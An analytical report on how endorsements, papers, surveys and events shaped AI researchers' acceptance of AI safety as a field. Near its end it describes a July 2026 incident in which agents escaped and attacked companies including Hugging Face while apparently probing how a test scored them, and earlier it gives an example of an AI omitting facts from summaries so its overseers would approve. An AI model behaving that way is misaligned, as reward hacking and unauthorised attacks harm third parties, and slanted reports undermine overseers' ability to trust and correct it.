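Opinions about the pace of development may have shifted more since then. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions differ: a researcher might want the most advanced projects slowed and everything else sped up. The later survey also followed the escape of OpenAI's agents that July, which gave researchers a reason for caution that didn't depend on senior endorsement or published research.

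### New people or changed minds

The rise from 2016 to 2022 might not mean that anybody changed their mind. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022. The 2022 group was a random half of the pool, so the full pool had about 8,500 authors. Even if every author from 2015 had still been publishing at these conferences, they would have made up less than a fifth of that pool. Most of the 2022 respondents had joined the field, or at least its leading conferences, after 2015.

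Endorsements and papers may have shaped the views of new researchers without changing the minds of existing ones. A student who started a doctorate in 2018 could find *Concrete Problems* on a reading list and see that a respected textbook author was worried, and so take the concern seriously from the start. Sceptics of 2015 may have kept their opinions and become outnumbered. The headline survey figures compare different people, so they don't show whether individuals changed their minds. In 2022, AI Impacts invited back everyone who had completed the earlier surveys so that it could compare the same people's answers over time.

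### A question that named Russell

AI Impacts told respondents that the argument was Stuart Russell's. The question in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) begins "Stuart Russell summarizes an argument", followed by a passage from his 2014 essay for Edge. The 2022 question opens the same way, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones.

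The answers therefore reflect respondents' opinions of Russell as well as of the argument. His name could have made the argument more persuasive to readers of his textbook, or less persuasive to deep-learning researchers who thought his kind of AI outdated. AI Impacts split respondents at random to test other changes of wording, but in all three rounds it showed his name to everyone who got this question, so nobody knows how they would have answered without it.

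Russell's name is a smaller problem for the trend, because it was in the question from the beginning. It could explain some of the rise only if it had become more influential by 2022. This is possible, since Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019 and spoke widely about it. But support for safety research rose by about as much, and no one's name appears in that question.

Two follow-up questions come closer to measuring whether researchers saw Russell's problem as a proper research topic. In 2016, 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 8% said it was more valuable. In 2022 the figures were 40% and 27%. The share who thought the problem was harder than others in the field rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in 2022, and stayed at 57% in 2023.

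Andrew Ng's objection that nobody could work on the danger productively yet had thus lost much of its support, though many researchers still held a version of it. A natural explanation is that the technical papers of 2016 to 2022 gave people something to work on. However, few respondents appear to have worked on safety themselves, judging by the narrow count of nine safety papers for 2019. Expressing approval in a survey took a few clicks, while changing research topics would have taken years.

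### Objections to the surveys

Critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its future. The survey's organizers tried to prevent this by describing the subject vaguely. In 2023 the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. They also used public information to compare people who answered with people who didn't, and reported no sign of a large bias.

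In 2016, people who ignored the survey had an average of 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Both gaps are larger than chance would explain, although Grace and colleagues called the differences between the groups small. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and those in industry were 61% as likely. The surveys therefore describe junior academics better than the senior people who decide what a department hires for. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

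None of this directly measures the opinions of people who didn't answer. Grace and colleagues also argue that committed worriers can't have dominated the 2023 sample, because only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. That figure leaves out people who had thought about it "a lot". In 2016, only 8% reported a great deal of thought about when human-level AI would arrive, but another 31% said "a lot". Respondents who had thought more about the question were also more concerned. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the question, and 5% among those who had thought little.

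So the absolute numbers may be somewhat too high. But the bias could explain the rise between 2016 and 2022 only if it had become much stronger in those six years, and the response rate fell only slightly, from 21% to 17%.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem for the forecasts. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every *task* by 2047 and every *occupation* by 2116, although the two are nearly the same. They also gave a higher chance of extinction "from human inability to control" advanced AI (a median of 10%) than of extinction from AI advances in general (5%). No one could consistently believe both, but different people answered the two questions. When the gap appeared in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise, or a result of people's tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one. The gap persisted in 2023 with several times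 as many answers, so noise is a poor explanation.

Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are not skilled forecasters, and cite research in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers worded the question. They defend the surveys as one piece of evidence among several. The trends in AI safety's standing are more reliable than the forecasts, because the wording stayed nearly constant. In 2023 the researchers also added work on biased AI to the examples of safety research shown to a random group. The answers hardly differed, so support for safety research doesn't seem to depend on whether the definition includes bias, a concern of AI ethics.

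Another complaint is that the widely quoted extinction figures came from a small part of the sample. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general question about extinction and 162 answered the question about losing control. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and that in 2023 the median answers to four differently worded questions were 5% in three cases and 10% in the other. This is a good reply for 2023, when each extinction question had between 655 and 1,321 answers, but a weaker one for 2022, which also had the highest average on extremely bad outcomes.

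### Concern without the concepts

The AI Impacts surveys show what researchers think but provide little evidence of where their views came from. In a survey published in 2025, Severin Field came closer to that question by asking 111 AI experts which safety ideas they knew and how they reacted to safety arguments.

He found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the reasoning behind Bostrom's paperclip maker. Even if all of that 21% agreed with the statement, another 57% of the experts agreed without having heard of the term. Their concern can't have come from papers that use it, which include much of the technical writing on loss of control. They might have met the idea under another name, as many people have through Russell's coffee-fetching robot, or been thinking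 of different catastrophes, such as engineered viruses. Many had presumably also seen famous colleagues' warnings, and nearly all had seen chatbots improve.

Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and concluded that people who want to communicate AI safety should begin by explaining its basic ideas. This would be evidence that technical content can persuade people if learning the ideas causes the concern. But concern may instead lead people to read more about AI safety, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

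*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who see unreleased models and use them in their own work. That experience may have persuaded them, but people who already expected fast progress may also be more likely to join such companies, and employees have a financial interest in believing that their product will transform the world.

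### Attempts at persuasion

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen at random from NeurIPS and ICML authors. Gates asked each of them about the future of AI, then made the case for worrying and invited objections. One example Gates used was an AI that runs a company and needs human approval for its decisions. If the AI writes the summary that its overseers read, it has a reason to leave out anything that might make them refuse. Gates afterward asked whether the interviews had changed the researchers' minds.

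Months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said their conversation with Gates had a lasting effect on their beliefs. About 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates was not well known in machine learning, so a famous name was not necessary to influence these researchers. They heard a specific case and had time to raise their own doubts and hear replies, which they could not have done with a signed statement or a paper.

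The researchers judged their own change of mind and reported it to Gates, who had tried to persuade them, so politeness may have raised the figure. A "lasting effect" could also be slight, or could be a firmer belief that the worry is mistaken. Gates had no comparison group, and some of the researchers would have changed their views in those months anyway. The gap between 51% and 15% fits the AI Impacts answers, which suggest that researchers' opinions seldom change what they work on.

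Gates then ran a pilot study with Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, to learn which introductions to AI safety appealed to machine learning researchers. In 2022 they showed essays and talks to 28 randomly chosen authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings to rank the pieces by preference.

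Jacob Steinhardt's essays *More Is Different for AI* came first. Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, argues that machine learning systems acquire new kinds of behaviour as they grow, so researchers can't rely only on experience with current models. A talk by Gates about the interviews came second, an appeal to language researchers by Sam Bowman of New York University third, and John Schulman's answers to common objections fourth. Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which AI Impacts had quoted in its surveys, came fifth, and a talk by Paul Christiano on current alignment research sixth. Introductions to the danger of misaligned AI by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked for Open Philanthropy, came last. Carlsmith's was the more philosophical.

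Gates and Burns concluded that participants preferred material that was more technical than philosophical and written for, and usually by, machine learning researchers. Content appears to have mattered more to participants than reputation, because Russell, the most eminent author on the list, ranked in the middle. The same evidence seems to support Hendrycks's focus on interesting technical problems rather than philosophical arguments.

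Reputation still confounds the result. Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman were respected in the participants' kind of machine learning, while Cotra and Carlsmith were outsiders, and readers may find an essay clearer when they trust its author. Russell's essay was also eight years old and mentioned nothing like a modern language model, so its age may have lowered its ratings more than his name raised them. With 28 participants, essays ranked next to each other could easily have swapped places, and the second-ranked essay was by one of the people running the study. The ratings measure how researchers received an essay, but someone can like an essay and agree with it without ever thinking about it again.

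None of these surveys and interviews included an experiment to separate the effect of an endorser's name from the effect of the argument. In a cheap version, researchers could randomly divide a few hundred NeurIPS authors into four groups. One would read Russell's passage with his name, one would read it without his name, one would see only a list of eminent people who share the worry, and one would get nothing. Answers to the AI Impacts questions a month later would show how much each treatment had changed participants' views. To learn about academic standing, the researchers would also have to check a few years later which participants had written a safety paper, supervised one or argued for hiring someone who had.

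## How endorsements and papers affected each other

Nobody has tested how much of Russell's influence on machine learning researchers came from his reputation. Economists have run an experiment on a similar question in peer review, and its result is relevant because an accepted paper is supposed to earn standing without help from anyone's reputation.

### A laureate's name and a novice's

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith had won the Nobel memorial prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and each saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers couldn't look up who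 wrote it.

Smith's name made people more willing to review. Among those who answered their invitations, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named him, 30.7% when it named no one, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Because the name on the invitation affected who agreed to review, the main comparison used only reviewers whose invitations had named no one. Some of them then saw a name on the manuscript, and others saw none.

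| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings on all six questions on the journal's form, including whether the data supported the conclusions, even though every copy had the same data.

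This was one paper in one field, and the leading machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. ICLR has done so since 2018, according to *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021). Reviewers can still learn the names from preprints. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023) reports that authors had posted a little over half of the NeurIPS 2019 submissions on arXiv, and that 21% of those, roughly one submission in nine overall, had been seen by at least one reviewer.

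Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, measured how much prestige affected acceptance among 10,416 ICLR submissions with scores near the cut-off, where an area chair has to make the decision. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points where a preprint had revealed the authors and 0.2 points where none had. If chairs had held the less prestigious papers to a higher standard, one would expect those papers to do better afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence that they did. Chairs may be using a known institution as a rough guide to quality, which blind review is meant to prevent.

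So a visible affiliation might change the decision on three or four of every hundred borderline papers, far fewer than Smith's name changed. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the effect of institutions, though, and personal fame could matter more. Reputation may well have helped a few early preprints from Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley, but an effect of this size can't explain the thousands of safety papers that conferences have accepted since.

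### Money, students and something to cite

Senior endorsement also brought in funding for research. The grants to Russell's centre and Bengio's institute created posts for people who wanted to work on safety, and money that followed the 2015 open letter supported some of Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*. Funding is the best-documented way that endorsement led to papers, but its effect was limited, because few safety papers appeared at the leading conferences until years later.

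It is harder to tell what drew students to the field. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Those three years included the release of ChatGPT, the extinction statement and a rush of hiring by AI companies, any of which could have attracted applicants.

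If a few researchers connect the rest of the field, counting papers may understate what early grants did. *What holds AI safety together*, by a group of doctoral students in social science, maps coauthorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It reports that universities are the most central institutions and that a small group of researchers with several affiliations holds the network together. The sample is small, and the students were still asking readers to check it.

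Papers influenced endorsements mostly at a late stage. By the time of the pause letter and the 2024 *Science* paper, senior scientists had safety research they could cite, which made their endorsements easier to defend. But the extinction statement, which politicians quoted most, cited nothing. There is little sign that papers prompted the first endorsements, and Bengio did most of his reading on safety after he had become worried.

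### From backflips to Bengio

Safety research helped bring about Bengio's endorsement, though nobody seems to have planned it. After the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, OpenAI's researchers applied the method to language, starting with summaries. In 2022 they used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train it further, much as the 2017 team had used comparisons of video clips.

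People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Christiano and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, both worked on InstructGPT, as did John Schulman, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, describing it as a sibling of InstructGPT trained with nearly the same methods. Within a few months, Bengio had changed his mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive.

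The last link in this chain is the weakest. Bengio was impressed by ChatGPT's command of language and apparent reasoning, but a model learns most of that from text before it receives any human feedback. The InstructGPT paper even found that preference training made the model somewhat worse on several standard language tests until the researchers adjusted the procedure. The training did make the model's abilities easier to use and notice. GPT-3 had been available since 2020 without alarming Bengio, but ChatGPT also ran on a newer model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

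Christiano argued in a forum post in early 2023 that research on training models with human feedback had mattered less to AI progress than critics supposed, because training on human-written examples alone works almost as well. If he is right, something like ChatGPT would have appeared anyway, and safety research at most brought Bengio's endorsement forward. Otherwise, safety researchers gained their most important convert by speeding up the technology they were worried about. Bengio now thinks that rewarding chatbots for answers people like is one source of their unintended goals.

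### Where they got in each other's way

Critics and some safety researchers also describe three conflicts between endorsements and papers.

Warnings about extinction may have hurt the reputation of technical work associated with them. Hendrycks kept the subject almost entirely out of *Unsolved Problems* to avoid alienating readers. Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as wary of alignment researchers as they would be of someone trying to convert them. Krueger has written that some established academics read confident claims on LessWrong and concluded that people there were at the peak of "mount stupid", most sure of themselves when they knew least.

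These remarks are good evidence that the field had a poor reputation, but they concern an online community more than famous scientists. No documented case has emerged of a reviewer rejecting a safety paper because of a senior scientist's warning, and the share of safety papers rose fastest in the year after the extinction statement. ICLR publishes the reviews of both rejected and accepted papers, so researchers could look for such cases there.

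The opposite complaint is that cautious papers left the larger claim, that AI poses an existential risk, undefended. The gap is easy to document. In the narrowest count, only about one conference paper in 740 dealt directly with AI that might work against people. When the mathematician Olle Häggström set out the case for existential risk, he referred newcomers to Bostrom's and Russell's books and to three surveys of the literature (Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). Caution may not have caused the gap, because the claim concerns machines that don't exist yet and even a bolder author may have had few experiments to run.

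Famous names may also take attention from junior authors. The sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect in 1968, in which eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. The September 2026 headlines about "AI pioneers" fit his description, since that paper's two lead authors were much less well known. But a famous co-author may get a junior colleague's work read by people who would otherwise have ignored it. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger in AI safety, so the complaint that junior authors lose out overall is unproven.

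### A community that funds, writes and endorses

A more fundamental criticism is that endorsements and papers were never two separate sources. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four parts of this community, which support one another: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, follow the community's career advice into a job at an AI company, and learn from its forums what counts as good safety research.

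Money is an important part of Ahmed and colleagues' account. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to these causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his company collapsed that year. The community carried on, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024, by Transformer's count. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating the community's claims first needs to understand its culture, because its members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations.

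The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. As Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, a paper's acceptance is a less independent judgement than it seems. The argument applies both to critics of AI companies and to the companies' own safety researchers, who face internal review before publishing.

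Ahmed and colleagues are right that one funder can support an endorser's centre, a student's fellowship and the resulting paper. Counting these as three signs of acceptance would mean counting one donor's opinion three times. But a claim's source doesn't settle whether it is true, and a reward-hacking experiment that other laboratories can repeat doesn't depend on its authors' connections. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is more closed than, for example, AI ethics. Their description also fits the field in 2019 better than in 2026. By 2026, about five in six safety papers at the leading conferences had no detectable link to a safety organisation or funder, although a student can absorb a community's ideas without taking its money.

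### Safety and ethics

AI ethics was the community most likely to object to safety's new prominence. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often the two sides work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. An author counted as "pure" if all the matching keywords came from one side's list, and "mixed" otherwise. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were between two people from the same side.

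The 83.1% figure appears to leave out the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the group, because the other published numbers reproduce it without them. Safety authors did 73.5% of their collaborating with other safety authors, and ethics authors did 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. For every 100 collaborations between the two fields, that gives about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, stayed within one field. Random pairing would have produced about 50%, so specialists do collaborate mostly within their own field, but they are fewer than half of the regular authors. The mixed group is probably too large, though, since one stray keyword is enough to put someone in it.

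Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the network as a whole. Path lengths are better evidence of separation, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels.

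The two sides overlapped more in their papers than in their people. When the researchers linked papers that shared an author, only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. They attribute this to a small number of authors who publish on both sides.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers dealt more with risks from future capabilities. Both discussed problems with opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance. The ethics papers all came from two specialist conferences, while many of the safety papers came from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers, so the sampling probably exaggerates the contrast.

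Much of the open hostility to AI safety followed endorsements. Häggström records a surge of complaints after the two statements of spring 2023, including an editorial in which *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Critics argued that safety was taking attention and money from present harms. Häggström replies that this assumes a fixed supply of both, and that a warning about extinction may also benefit AI ethics if it makes the public care more about AI in general.

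Häggström cites two preliminary studies. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of action on ethical problems. Neither study settles whether safety and ethics compete, since ChatGPT was drawing attention to every aspect of AI in 2023 and participants in an experiment can support a cause without giving anything up. Häggström says openly that his sympathies are mostly with safety, but his evidence is better than that of the critics, who have mostly asserted that the two compete.

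Häggström also argues that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give examples of another kind of hostility, contempt, in both directions. Some critics impute bad motives to the founders of AI safety, while others dismiss ethics as non-technical work that doesn't matter to humanity's long-term future. They recommend that the two sides work on shared problems while acknowledging their disagreements. On this evidence, technical papers give the two sides more common ground than the public statements did.

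### Better models and a break-in

People could see that AI had improved without endorsements or papers. Researchers who dismissed loss of control in 2015 because machines could barely describe a photograph had less reason to do so once anyone could hold a conversation with one. This improvement explains why the literature on language models grew so quickly, and why Bengio and Hinton spoke out when they did. It doesn't explain as well why surveys found that support for safety research rose between 2016 and 2022 while forecasts of human-level AI stayed the same. It also doesn't explain why LeCun saw the same systems and drew the opposite conclusion.

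The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a different kind of evidence because it harmed real companies, including Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. *The AI Safety Vibe Shift* (Wright, 2026), a NonZero Newsletter conversation with Krueger recorded that month, refers to the incident in a chapter title as "the warning shot heard round the world".

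A sceptic could more easily ignore an open letter or a paper about simulated robots than an attack on a company whose software many machine learning researchers use. In the November survey, most AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is consistent with this, though the survey can't show how much of that opinion was new.

The incident was also partly connected to the other two sources. *Concrete Problems* had described reward hacking ten years earlier, so a researcher who knew the paper could recognise the agents' behaviour as a known fault, where others might have seen an ordinary security failure. Many people also heard about the break-in from safety researchers such as Krueger, who explained what they thought it meant.

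Better models may have made AI safety more respectable while moving some of its most important work out of the institutions that award academic standing. According to Transformer, training one of the most advanced systems takes more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university can afford. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study such models.

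Separating the three explanations would require asking comparable researchers the same questions much more often. AI Impacts could survey a different random sample of authors every month instead of running a large survey every year or two. If concern jumped after a new model or an accident, in a month with no major statement, that would favour progress as the explanation, while a jump after a statement in a month without such events would favour endorsement. Papers have slower effects, so their influence would appear as a gradual rise concentrated in the subfields where researchers read and cite safety work.

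Even with monthly surveys, it would have been hard to separate the effects of two events in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in and company employees published "Pacing the Frontier" within weeks of each other. An experiment could do so by having researchers who had heard of neither read a plain account of the break-in, the employees' statement with its signatures, or a technical paper on reward hacking, and then answer the same questions about whether loss of control is a proper research topic. It would have to be done soon, or outside machine learning, because few people in the field can still be unaware of the break-in.
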